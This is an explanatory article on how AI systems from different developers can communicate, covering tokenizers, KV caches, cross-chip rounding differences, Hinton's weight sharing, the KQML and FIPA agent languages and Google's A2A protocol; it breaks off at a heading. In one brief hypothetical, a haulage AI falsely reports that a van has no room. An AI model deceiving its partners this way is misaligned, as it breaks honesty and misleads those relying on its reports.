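# How separately built AI systems can communicate and coordinate

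## What two AI systems must share before they can work together

AI systems built by different developers usually communicate so that they can carry out a task together. They may run on different platforms, meaning different chips and low-level software. They may also have different weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training and that determine its behaviour, and so encode what they know in different ways. They can exchange ordinary text or messages in an agreed format, and researchers have begun to pass the internal states of one model directly into another. How well these methods work matters for everyday engineering and for the more distant idea of a collective superintelligence, a group of systems that together far outperforms any present mind or organisation.

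### Four kinds of mismatch

Suppose system A runs the stockroom of a furniture warehouse and system B schedules vans for a haulage firm. Different developers built them, and they run on different makes of chip. A needs a van from B to get 40 chairs to a school by Friday.

The bits B receives may differ from the bits A sent. Standard text encoding stores the digit 4 as 00110100 and the digit 0 as 00110000, so one flipped bit turns an order for 40 chairs into an order for 00. Network software catches nearly all such faults, so the developers of A and B can mostly ignore them. But they still have to agree on the form of the message. A may write 3 April as 03/04 when B's software expects the month first, or send a paragraph when B's software accepts only a record with named fields.

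Even if the form is also right, the two systems may differ over meaning. A uses "by Friday" to mean that the chairs will be in the school hall on Friday morning, while B takes it to mean that the van will leave the depot before midnight on Friday. Neither will notice the mismatch until someone at the school reports that the chairs haven't arrived. Finally, the systems may have different aims, which a better date format would not fix. The warehouse wants its chairs out early and the haulage firm wants full vans, so B might understand the request perfectly and still falsely reply that Thursday's van has no room.

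### Shannon and Weaver

The engineering theory of communication covers only part of what two AI systems must share to work together. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, described a source that selects a message, a transmitter that turns it into a signal, a channel that carries the signal and may add noise, a receiver that turns the signal back into a message, and a destination. He acknowledged that messages usually have meaning but set it aside because "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." In his theory, the sender picks one message from a set of possible ones, and when all are equally likely, the size of the set determines the amount of information. If B offers 16 equally likely delivery slots, A's choice carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits, regardless of what the slots are.

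This works only if A and B have the same list in the same order. If A counts the slots from Sunday and B counts them from Monday, the van will come on the wrong day even if the four bits arrive without error. The computer scientist Madhu Sudan started from this problem. Classical theory, he wrote in *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, lets one designer build the encoder and the decoder together, which is reasonable for a telephone network but much less so for machines from different makers that must act on the bits they receive.

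A year after Shannon's paper, Warren Weaver returned to the question of meaning in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), dividing communication problems into three levels. Level A is technical and concerns how accurately the symbols are transmitted. Level B is semantic and concerns how precisely they convey the intended meaning. Level C, effectiveness, concerns whether the received meaning leads to the conduct the sender wanted. Any limit at Level A also applies to the other two levels, since both depend on the delivered symbols. Weaver suspected that the separation into levels was artificial, and he proposed additions to Shannon's diagram, including a source of "semantic noise" that distorts meaning.

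In the delivery case, the bits belong to Level A and the meaning to Level B. Form has no level of its own and is part of the coding in Shannon's diagram, which a single designer would have specified. For systems A and B, it deserves separate treatment because it is the one mismatch that developers can remove by publishing a standard. The aim is only part of Level C, since system B could also fail to send a van because it has none. Weaver's definition considers conduct from the sender's side, but system B has an owner too.

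A can ask whether B has understood, but Weaver thought that this could never settle the matter completely, because the other party may have misunderstood the question. In a footnote he passed on a story about the horses of Elberfeld, which appeared to do arithmetic but were reacting to movements of their trainer's head. When their owner asked whether they could see such small movements, the horses spelled out an emphatic "No". A language model's "Understood" is similarly weak evidence until the van arrives at the right time.

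### How a language model holds a sentence

Suppose A and B are both language models, programs that repeatedly predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To see what they could exchange besides text, we need to know what happens to a sentence inside them.

The model's tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. Computers store text as bytes, and the usual kind of tokenizer starts from the 256 possible bytes and merges common sequences into longer tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, every longer token is made this way, and *One Byte, One Token* (2026) puts the average token length at 4.35 bytes in English. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, and every developer assigns these numbers as it chooses. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, ran the same public texts through the tokenizers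 of three current models.

| | Qwen3.8-27B | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary entries in use | 248,077 | 200,061 | 130,560 |
| Token number of the letter A | 32 | 65 | 54 |
| Bytes per token, English web text | 4.43 | 4.68 | 4.62 |
| Bytes per token, Thai web text | 10.28 | 2.87 | 6.66 |
| Bytes per token, Hebrew web text | 3.64 | 2.27 | 1.68 |
| Numbers in one embedding | 5,120 | 6,144 | 2,048 |

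The row for the letter A follows from the ordering rules that Zhang and colleagues give for single bytes. If the MiniMax model sent its number for A, 65, to the Qwen model, the Qwen model would decode it as a lower-case b. The models also split numbers differently. Qwen3.8 splits them into single digits and MiniMax into groups of up to three, so order number 1450 is four tokens in Qwen3.8 and two in MiniMax.

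The model then replaces each token number with an embedding, a list of numbers it learned in training to represent that token. Models that share a vocabulary can still have different embeddings. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B use the same vocabulary, but each embedding has 4,096 numbers in Qwen3.5-9B and 5,120 in Qwen3.8-27B.

An embedding from the vocabulary is the same wherever the token occurs, but the sense of a word depends on its neighbours. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, deals with this through attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced it for machine translation. From the list for each token, a layer of the network computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of the current token with the key of every token it may look at, which gives one score per token. Then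 it turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists. In the sentence "The depot is small and it closes at six", the query for "it" might closely match the key for "depot", so the result for "it" would contain much of the value for "depot". Each layer does this several times in parallel, and each run is called a head. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts on the next.

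The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (Kvedaras and Rasymas, 2026) reports that this cache takes up 147 KB per token in the older model Qwen3-8B. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 36 layers with 8 key-value heads each. For every token, each head stores one key and one value of 128 numbers, at two bytes a number, so the total is 36 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes. A token of English text is about four bytes, so the cache is more than 30,000 times as large as the text.

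To continue a conversation without rereading it, B would need A's KV cache. Kvedaras and Rasymas point out that B normally has to reread the conversation. One obstacle to sharing the cache is that the two systems' caches may be different kinds of object. Kvedaras and Rasymas surveyed seven families of open models on 3 November 2026 and found that within a year every family except Meta's had moved its newest model away from plain keys and values. Some models now store a compressed list for each token. Others use many of their layers to store a single fixed-size matrix that summarises the whole text, as Qwen3.8-27B does in 48 of its 64 layers.

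### Why the numbers differ between models

Model families differ in the number of layers, the length of their internal lists, the layout of attention and the number of key-value heads. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* that, because of these differences, one model cannot directly read the state that another has computed. Equal shapes are not enough to make that state readable. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B have the same tokenizer and the same number of layers and key-value heads, but Kvedaras and Rasymas still had to fit a translator between their caches.

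Separately trained models can represent the same word with different numbers, because training starts from random weights and rewards a model for its predictions, whatever numbers it uses to reach them. Suppose each word is represented by two numbers, and one training run places "warehouse" at (1, 0) and "depot" at (0.8, 0.6). A second run learns the same relations but with everything rotated by 90 degrees, so "warehouse" is at (0, 1) and "depot" is at (−0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the two words is 0.8 in each run, so the words are equally close in both. If the second model sends its vector for "warehouse", (0, 1), to the first, the dot product is 0 with the first model's "warehouse" and 0.6 with its "depot". The first model therefore matches the vector to "depot" and sends the van there instead of to the warehouse.

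In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained one small network several times from scratch on images of handwritten digits, making it describe each image with only two numbers. Treated as coordinates, these numbers put the images in different positions every time, but the distances between images stayed roughly the same. *Word Embeddings* (2020) describes the same effect for words, where two runs of one method on the same text produce spaces at a random angle to each other. These runs differ in little except chance. Models from two developers also differ in data and design, so their numbers may not be related by anything as simple as a rotation.

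In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the same texts to five finished models, each of which turns a passage into a list of 768 numbers. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between models built on different base networks, the similarity was between −0.03 and 0.04, and a search for the matching passage among 8,192 candidates did no better than chance. Among the three models built on the same base, Google's BERT, the similarity was 0.38 to 0.68, and the right passage came first at least 99% of the time without translating one model's numbers into another's. A shared base seems to keep models' numbers partly aligned even after developers have trained the models for years in different places.

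### Three kinds of pair

How hard it is for A and B to work together therefore depends on what they already have in common, and that varies enormously.

The easiest case is *copies on different platforms*, where two instances with the same weights run on different makes of chip. They share a tokenizer, embeddings and a cache format, and their internal numbers match except for small differences caused by the hardware's arithmetic. In principle, one copy could use the other's cache unchanged, provided the software on both sides stores it in the same layout. However, having the same weights does not give the copies a shared aim. If the warehouse and the haulage firm each rented a copy of one model, they would still give the copies different instructions.

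A and B are *different models trained on similar human data*. Developers rarely publish their training texts, so it is hard to establish how similar the data is, but models train on so much text that two training sets are unlikely to be wholly separate. Qwen3 alone learned from about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. A and B both read English, and both have seen thousands of delivery notes. They can therefore communicate in text without any preparation, and "by Friday" is about as ambiguous between them as it would be between two human dispatchers. Their tokens, embeddings and caches do not match, so somebody has to train a translator for anything they exchange below the level of text.

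*Systems with no common background* share no weights, training data or language. No two of today's large language models fit this description, since all of them learn from human text. Two groups of artificial agents that had each invented a private code from scratch would come closer. Sudan compares such systems to a traveller and a resident of a city where people speak a language the traveller doesn't know. The two can exchange any number of bits without conveying anything about the way to the station. Weaver thought that people could soon establish the symbol for "yes" in any language by trying it out, but he was writing about speech between people, who can also point at what they are talking about.

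## What a difference in hardware changes

Two copies of a model with the same weights can answer the same question differently if they run on chips from different makers. These differences are small enough that the copies can still work together and even train as one model. The differences would be much larger on analogue chips, which compute with continuous voltages or currents instead of zeros and ones.

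### How rounding changes an answer

Chips store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format, FP32, keeps 24 binary digits, so the numbers it can store near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. Suppose a chip adds 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 in this format. If it adds the two large numbers first, they cancel and the total is 1. If it adds 100,000,000 and 1 first, it rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, the nearest number it can store, and the total is 0.

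Language models often run in a coarser 16-bit format, BF16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, a chip that adds the two small numbers first gets about 1.0078, but a chip that starts with 1 and adds each small number in turn gets exactly 1, because each is too small on its own to round the total up to the next BF16 number. In FP32 both orders give the same total.

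A model constantly adds up long lists like this. In Qwen3.8-27B the list for each token has 5,120 numbers, so multiplying it by one column of weights means adding 5,120 products. The chip splits the products into groups, adds up the groups in parallel and combines the subtotals. The fastest way to do this depends on the chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for the fastest settings on three NVIDIA chips, the A100, the L40S and the H100. The search picked the same settings on all three chips for only three of nine typical multiplications.

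The copies therefore compute slightly different probabilities for the next token. The same token usually still ranks first, but the order can change when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model reached the same point in the same answer in two runs. In one run it gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model always took the most probable token, so one answer continued with "know" and the other with "have". After that the two runs had different texts to continue, so even exact arithmetic would not have made the answers match again.

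### How large the differences are

Yuan and colleagues tested four models, each with seven or eight billion weights, on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. They ran each model on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of NVIDIA chip (L40S and A100), two or four chips at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The models always took the most probable token, so each would have given identical answers on all 12 set-ups if the arithmetic had been exact. The table shows the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups for two of the models, one of which reasons at length in writing before it answers. AIME 2024 and MATH500 are sets of mathematics problems.

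| Spread across 12 set-ups | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on AIME 2024, reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) | 9.15 points | 0 |
| Accuracy on AIME 2024, ordinary model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 1.71 points | 0 |
| Accuracy on MATH500, reasoning model | 1.04 points | 0.12 points |
| Length of answer on AIME 2024, reasoning model | 9,190 tokens | 0 |
| Length of answer on AIME 2024, ordinary model | 211 tokens | 0 |

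In BF16, the reasoning model's answers diverged at some point on more than 90% of the MATH500 problems, against 2.2% in FP32. The 9.15-point spread is less serious than it looks, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. When Yuan and colleagues had the reasoning model sample tokens according to their probabilities, and averaged 64 attempts at each problem, the spread in BF16 fell to 0.37 points. That test varied the number of chips and the batch size but not the type of chip. It suggests that the set-up affects a copy's individual answers much more than its average accuracy.

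Even copies of a model on identical chips can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of the variation that users of a single server see to batch size. The server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Users can't control this size because it depends on how many other people are sending requests. According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. It got only one after rewriting the low-level routines so that batch size no longer affected the results.

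One remedy is to compute everything in FP32, but this doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues proposed storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each multiplication, which needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4%. Cooper and colleagues instead fixed the order of the additions. Their version of the model's main multiplications gave identical bits on all three NVIDIA chips and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the method of Yuan and colleagues. They also found that the prompt, rather than the hardware, caused some divergence. One Llama model's standard prompt includes the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the chips different inputs, and this alone made answers diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts.

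All of these chips come from NVIDIA. According to *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026), engineers would need control over every low-level routine on both sides to fix the order of additions across two makers' chips. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared five accelerators on more than 100,000 automatically generated variants of 4,000 real machine-learning models. More than 5% of outputs on the Mac and Huawei platforms showed discrepancies. The rate could be lower for the models people use, since many of the variants were probably unusual.

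For the warehouse and the haulage firm, this means that two copies of one model cannot be relied on to make the same choice independently. If two delivery slots are equally good, the copies may choose different ones, although they could agree on a slot by exchanging a single line of text. It also means that an auditor who replays an answer on another chip may get different text, which makes it harder to prove what code a machine is running.

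### Faults on one maker's chips

Copies on different platforms can also behave differently for reasons other than rounding. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each platform needs its own software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September of that year. One fault, unrelated to the make of chip, sent some requests to servers set up for very long texts. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

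The other two faults were on TPUs. One was a wrong setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other began with a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude computed the probabilities of the next token in 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for the chip, had moved some steps to 32 bits. The steps then disagreed on which token was most probable, and sometimes that token was dropped from the list of candidates. Anthropic found this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. For certain batch sizes, the shortcut returned completely wrong results.

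Anthropic's tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A partner system could easily miss it too. If system B had been exchanging messages with a copy of Claude on TPUs, it might occasionally have received a garbled sentence that a copy on NVIDIA chips would not have written, and B could not have traced the error to the platform from the message alone.

### Training one model on chips from several makers

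Combining different makers' chips is harder for training than for answering questions, because in training the chips have to exchange numbers at every step. Each maker supplies communication software that works only with its own chips. The usual workaround has been to copy the data into an ordinary processor's memory, send it over the network and copy it to the receiving chip. In *HetCCL*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that the two extra copies in a large transfer took more than 3.8 times as long as copying the data within the chips' own memory. Their system sends the data directly between the chips, over a type of network connection the makers have in common, and each maker's software adds up the numbers within its own group of chips.

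With this method, a training step for Llama3-8B took 7.6% longer on one NVIDIA server and one server from an unnamed maker than on two NVIDIA servers. Wang and colleagues also used a mixed pair of chips to answer questions with Qwen2-7B, with one chip processing the prompt and the other generating the answer. This requires passing the KV cache from the first chip to the second, so one copy of a model can continue where another left off on a different make of chip. Throughput was 33% lower than with two NVIDIA chips. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the other maker's slower hardware, not to the transfer.

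In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) connected a machine with eight NVIDIA chips to one with eight AMD chips. They gave the AMD chips slightly fewer of the model's layers because these chips were slower. The mixed system's throughput was 98.2% of the NVIDIA-only figure for LLaMA-8B and 94.4% for Qwen2-7B. These figures must be per chip, since the mixed system had twice as many chips as the NVIDIA machine. The AMD machine alone reached about 97% and 92%, so combining the two machines without any loss would have given roughly 98.7% and 96%. By this estimate, combining them reduced throughput by about half a percent for LLaMA-8B and just under 2% for Qwen2-7B, and the rest of the reduction came from the AMD chips being slower.

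The model's error fell along almost the same curve on the mixed system as on either maker's chips alone. However, the test covered only 500 training steps on two machines, and Hu and colleagues, who work for the company Zettabyte AI, report that training often froze before they got it to run stably. According to *MemX* (2026), large models typically need thousands of chips for months, and developers generally use clusters of NVIDIA chips alone.

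### How copies pool what they learn

The chips in these experiments were training one model together. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued that this ability to share weights is the great advantage of digital minds over biological ones. In the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023), he wrote that thousands of identical copies can each study different data and then use averaging to share what they have learned.

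After reading its share of the data, each copy computes a gradient, which measures how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller. For example, if a weight is 0.50 and the first copy would raise it by 0.04 while the second would lower it by 0.01, they average the two changes and both set the weight to 0.515. When they have done this for every weight, each copy has also learned from the data that the other read.

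The copies do not have to combine their results after every step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) trained eight copies of a model with two billion weights on two generations of Google's TPUs, combining their results from time to time. The slowest copies ran 18% behind the fastest. When the system waited for all eight copies at every exchange, it did useful work 84% of the time, and the model's average score on text tasks was 54.4. When it went ahead with whichever copies were ready after a short grace period, useful work rose to 100% and the score was 55.3. Without the grace period, the score dropped to 51.4. Copies on unequal hardware can therefore combine what they learn with very little loss of time or performance, at least when one company makes all the chips and the model is small.

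### Mortal computation

A digital chip uses energy to make every circuit behave exactly as specified, so that the same weights work on any chip. Hinton also argues that an analogue device could use much less power by allowing its circuits to vary and learning to make use of their quirks. The learned weights would then suit only that device. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails.

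Suppose an analogue device reports which of two signals is stronger by subtracting the second from the first. Manufacturing flaws make its first connection pass on 0.8 times its setting and its second 1.25 times. Training finds the settings 1.25 and −0.8, which give effective strengths of 1 and −1. For signals of 3 and 4, the output is −1, so the device correctly reports that the second is stronger. If someone copies the settings to another device whose flaws are the other way round, the effective strengths become about 1.56 and −0.64. The output is then about +2.1, and the device wrongly reports that the first signal is stronger. For comparison, when Cooper and colleagues ran the same multiplications on different NVIDIA chips in 32-bit arithmetic, the largest differences were about five millionths of the size of the output.

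Unknown quirks also make learning harder. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, requires knowing exactly what the network computed between input and output, which isn't possible on an analogue device. Hinton therefore proposed Forward-Forward, which *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) dates to November 2022. This method adjusts the weights using only passes from input to output, so it could run on low-power analogue hardware.

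Mortal computers cannot average their weights, because weights that suit one device do not suit another. Instead, a younger device has to learn by imitating an older one's outputs, which Hinton describes as slow and painful. Engineers also train digital models this way and call it distillation. In its fuller form, the student sees the probabilities the teacher gave to all possible answers. If it sees 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have", it learns that the teacher rated the two words almost equally likely, and not just that the teacher chose "know". DeepSeek made the reasoning model in the table above with the simpler form, which shows the student only the teacher's chosen words, by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on text written by its own, much larger model R1.

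### How much each method can carry

Hinton estimated that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange roughly a trillion bits when they average their weights, in an interview quoted on CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. He puts human communication at about 100 bits per sentence, according to a listener's lecture notes, *Hinton*. One exchange of weights would then carry as many bits as about ten billion sentences, which would take a person about 1,600 years to say at one sentence every five seconds.

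Digital systems can also send other things, and including them changes the comparison. The sizes below are based on 16 bits per probability or weight and the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, except for the size of a sentence, which is Hinton's estimate.

| What the sender passes on | Size | Who can use it directly |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence (Hinton's estimate) | about 100 bits | anyone who knows the language |
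| One token | at most 18 bits | any model, once it is decoded to text |
| The probabilities of all 248,077 possible tokens | 4 million bits | models with the same vocabulary |
| A trillion weights | 16 trillion bits | copies of the same model |

The network cards in one of the machines Hu and colleagues used could send those 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes, in about five seconds at full speed.

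### Objections

Hinton's numbers measure the size of the message, which can be far greater than the amount of information in it. If a copy learns from one page of text, about 3,000 bytes or 24,000 bits, the resulting changes to a trillion weights fill 16 trillion bits. Another copy with the same weights and training program could work out those changes from the page, apart from rounding. Sending them saves the second copy the work of learning but gives it hardly any information beyond what is on the page. With more training data, the weights can be smaller than the text they were trained on. The model in the DiLoCo experiment trained on 26 billion tokens, or roughly 100 gigabytes of text, while its weights take up only 4 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

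Another reason sentences are slow is that humans speak slowly. A digital system could send two terabytes of text over the same network in the same five seconds, but the receiver would need a long time to read it. Digital systems are therefore limited by how fast they can learn from examples, not by how fast they can send them.

The analogue half of the argument is also open to doubt. In the example with two connections, an engineer who measured the second device's flaws could calculate the right settings for it, 0.8 and −1.25. Billions of connections that interact and drift over time would pose a much harder engineering problem, but it doesn't look impossible. It is also unclear whether large analogue networks will work well enough for this to matter. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) notes that noise builds up in analogue circuits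 and that Forward-Forward is less effective than backpropagation. Existing designs also have to convert analogue signals to digital ones for storage, and the converters take up most of the chip's area and power. As a remedy, the paper proposes letting each artificial neuron output only 0 or 1, which makes the hardware partly digital.

A more important limitation for systems from different developers is that being digital is not enough to let them share weights. A column in Communications of the ACM on how AI systems might work together suggests combining their weights only where the systems are "essentially identical in structure". Qwen3.8-27B and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash have different dimensions and encode what they know differently, so averaging their weights would make no sense. Unless somebody builds a translator between their internal states, two such models are in much the same position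 as Hinton's analogue devices, and each can learn only from the other's outputs.

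## Ordinary language and published message standards

AI systems from different developers mostly communicate in text, using ordinary sentences, records in a published format, or a mixture of both. Turning a system's internal state into text loses much of the detail, but the receiver can read the text whatever chips or weights the sender uses. Engineers began writing standards for such messages long before any program could read ordinary sentences well.

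### The agent languages of the 1990s

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a research effort that the US defence agency ARPA supported. Its designers wanted agents, programs that act for an owner and deal with other programs, to exchange knowledge even when different groups had built them. Finin, Fritzson and colleagues (1994), in *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, described a message as a piece of content wrapped in a statement of its purpose. In KQML, warehouse system A could have asked haulage system B for the delivery day of an order like this:

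```
(ask-one
  :content (DELIVERY-DAY order-1450 ?day)
  :receiver system-B
  :language LPROLOG
  :ontology HAULAGE)
```

The opening word, called the performative, specifies what B should do with the content. A uses "ask-one" to request a single answer, "ask-all" to request every answer as one set, and "subscribe" to request a new reply whenever there is news. Other performatives help agents find each other through a go-between called a facilitator. If A sends "recruit", the facilitator finds an agent that can answer and has it reply to A directly. If A sends "recommend", the facilitator returns only the name of a suitable agent.

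KQML software read the content only to find where it began and ended. To use the content, B had to know its language, here a form of the programming language Prolog, and its ontology, an agreed set of terms and their meanings. The haulage ontology would have to state, for example, whether DELIVERY-DAY is the day the goods leave or the day they arrive. Finin and colleagues expected many ontologies, for fields such as scheduling, biology and medicine, rather than one for everything. KQML therefore gave agents a common format for the outer message, but developers in each field still had to define the vocabulary for the content.

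The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, or FIPA, was a non-profit association in Geneva with 56 members from 17 countries in January 2000. Its agent communication language, FIPA-ACL, looked much like KQML and had message types such as "inform", "agree", "cancel" and "call for proposal". FIPA (2002) published the final library of these types as a standard. Each type had a formal definition based on what the agents believe. The definition of "confirm" in an earlier FIPA document was:

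⟨i, confirm(j, φ)⟩
Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ BᵢUⱼφ
Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Here i is the sender, j the receiver and φ the statement, while B means "believes" and U means "is uncertain about". An agent may confirm a statement only if it believes the statement and believes that the receiver is uncertain about it. The intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe it too, but whether that happens depends on how much the receiver trusts the sender.

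### Singh's objection

In 1998 Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected that nobody could check from outside whether an agent complied with a definition of this kind. Suppose B confirms that the van will leave on Thursday, but the van stays in the depot. B broke the standard only if it did not believe its own message; otherwise it was merely wrong. To find out, A's developer would have to examine B's beliefs, and the haulage firm probably treats B's code as a trade secret.

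Even an agent's full code might not show whether it complied. Few programs keep an explicit list of beliefs, and two programs with identical lists can still behave differently. In practice, an agent counted as compliant if its developer said it was, which is a poor test when two firms disagree about whose system was at fault.

The belief conditions also ruled out some useful messages. At the end of a negotiation, B may want to confirm the agreed price of £90 for the record, but the definition above forbids this because B knows that A is no longer uncertain about the price. Requiring agents to be sincere is similarly awkward in bargaining, where both sides may have reasons to mislead each other.

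Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, argued for defining messages by their public, social meaning instead. He based this meaning on commitments. At an auction, for example, a bidder owes the price even if he raised his hand by mistake. If "confirm" commits B to sending the van on Thursday, an outsider can check whether B kept its commitment using a log of the messages and a record of traffic at the depot gate. These records don't show whether B lied or the van broke down, and both firms must still agree on what "on Thursday" means.

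KQML's more immediate problem was that developers drifted into dialects. *The KQML Language* allowed a community of agents to add performatives if its members agreed on how to interpret them, while the reserved ones had to work in the standard way. Yet Singh found in 1998 that agents from different vendors still could not communicate, and that many KQML agents used variants of "tell" for nearly everything. Singh (2018) later gave a general explanation in the lecture slides for *Service-Oriented Computing*. One broad meaning for a message type is rarely adequate for a particular application, so developers build in extra meaning and leave it undocumented.

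### What language models changed

A KQML agent could not use the term DELIVERY-DAY unless a programmer had written code for it. A language model can usually work out what an unfamiliar field name means, or recognise the same request in different words, because it has learned from vast amounts of text in which people use such expressions. Models from different developers share this background, and it does much of what an ontology used to do.

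In *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) say that ordinary language lets models with different internal designs communicate, but they name two drawbacks. Running a language model costs far more than running a conventional program that does the same narrow job. Ordinary language is also ambiguous. For example, if a user asks for a temperature in Fahrenheit and the agent's weather tool returns Celsius, the agent has to notice the difference and convert the figure.

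An ontology also settled points that ordinary usage leaves open. A model cannot learn from its training text whether a particular haulage firm counts delivery days from order or from payment, so it has to find out from the message, from its instructions or by asking.

### An exchange under A2A

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, takes advantage of language models by letting agents describe a job in ordinary language. It fixes the form of messages and the stages of a job, but has no equivalent of KQML's required ontology. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) and *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) explain how an exchange works. In the delivery case, A is the client, which wants something done, and B is the remote agent, which does it.

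A first needs B's Agent Card, a structured file that B publishes at a fixed path on its web domain. The card gives B's name, a description, the addresses where B accepts requests, how a client can prove its identity, and a list of skills with example requests. A could also get the card from a registry or from its own developer. A2A does not define how agents should search a registry, so A must already know the haulage firm's domain or have some other way of finding it. Since version 1.0, the firm can sign the card cryptographically, which lets A check that the card is genuine but not how well B delivers chairs.

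Next, A proves its identity by one of the methods on the card, such as a secret key or OAuth, the system many websites use for logins. A must get the key outside the protocol, perhaps when the two firms sign a contract. An early version of the specification from Google requires the client to send its credentials with every request and the server to check them each time.

A now calls an operation named SendMessage. The message has one or more parts, each holding text, a file or structured data. A might write "Please deliver 40 chairs to the school by Friday" and attach a delivery note. B can reply at once, which would be enough for a simple question about prices, or open a task. A task has an ID number, a history and a current state. By default, SendMessage returns only when the task finishes or pauses, so A should ask for an immediate return if the delivery will take days.

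The task starts as "submitted" and becomes "working" when B starts on it. If B needs to know which entrance to use, it changes the state to "input required" and waits for A's answer. A similar state covers missing credentials. A can follow the task by requesting its state at intervals, keeping a connection open to receive updates as they occur, or giving B an address for notifications. The last method suits long jobs, because A doesn't have to stay connected.

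When B finishes, it returns the result as an artifact, such as a signed delivery receipt, and marks the task "completed". A task can also end as "failed", "cancelled" or "rejected". If A sends another message to a task that has ended, it gets an error.

B remains opaque throughout the exchange. A receives only what B sends and has no access to its model, memory, tools or reasoning, so the chips and weights of the two systems make no difference here. This opacity also distinguishes A2A from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting an agent to tools and data. B might use MCP to look up free vans in a database, but the lookup would not be visible to A.

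The table separates what A2A prescribes from what the agents or their developers have to settle themselves.

| Step | What A2A prescribes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Finding B | the place and fields of the card | how B words its skills, and whether the description is true |
| Proving identity | the list of accepted methods | how A obtains its credentials |
| Making the request | the structure of messages and their parts | what the text or data in a part means |
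| Following the task | the names of the states and errors | what must happen before B reports "completed" |
| Receiving the result | the form of an artifact | whether the contents are correct |

The most important fields on the card contain ordinary language. In Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, the name is "human-readable" text and the description explains what kind of work the agent does. Another agent reads the skills to decide whether to send this agent work, so Ghumare compares the example requests to advertising copy rather than documentation.

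A2A also meets part of Singh's objection. It defines the stages of a task by the messages agents send, which software can check from outside, and not by the agents' beliefs. In version 1.0, for instance, the server reports an error if an agent sends a status update before creating a task. But "completed" is no easier to check than "confirm" was. B could use it when the van is booked, when the van leaves or when somebody signs for the chairs, and all three would be valid A2A messages.

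### Who runs A2A and who uses it

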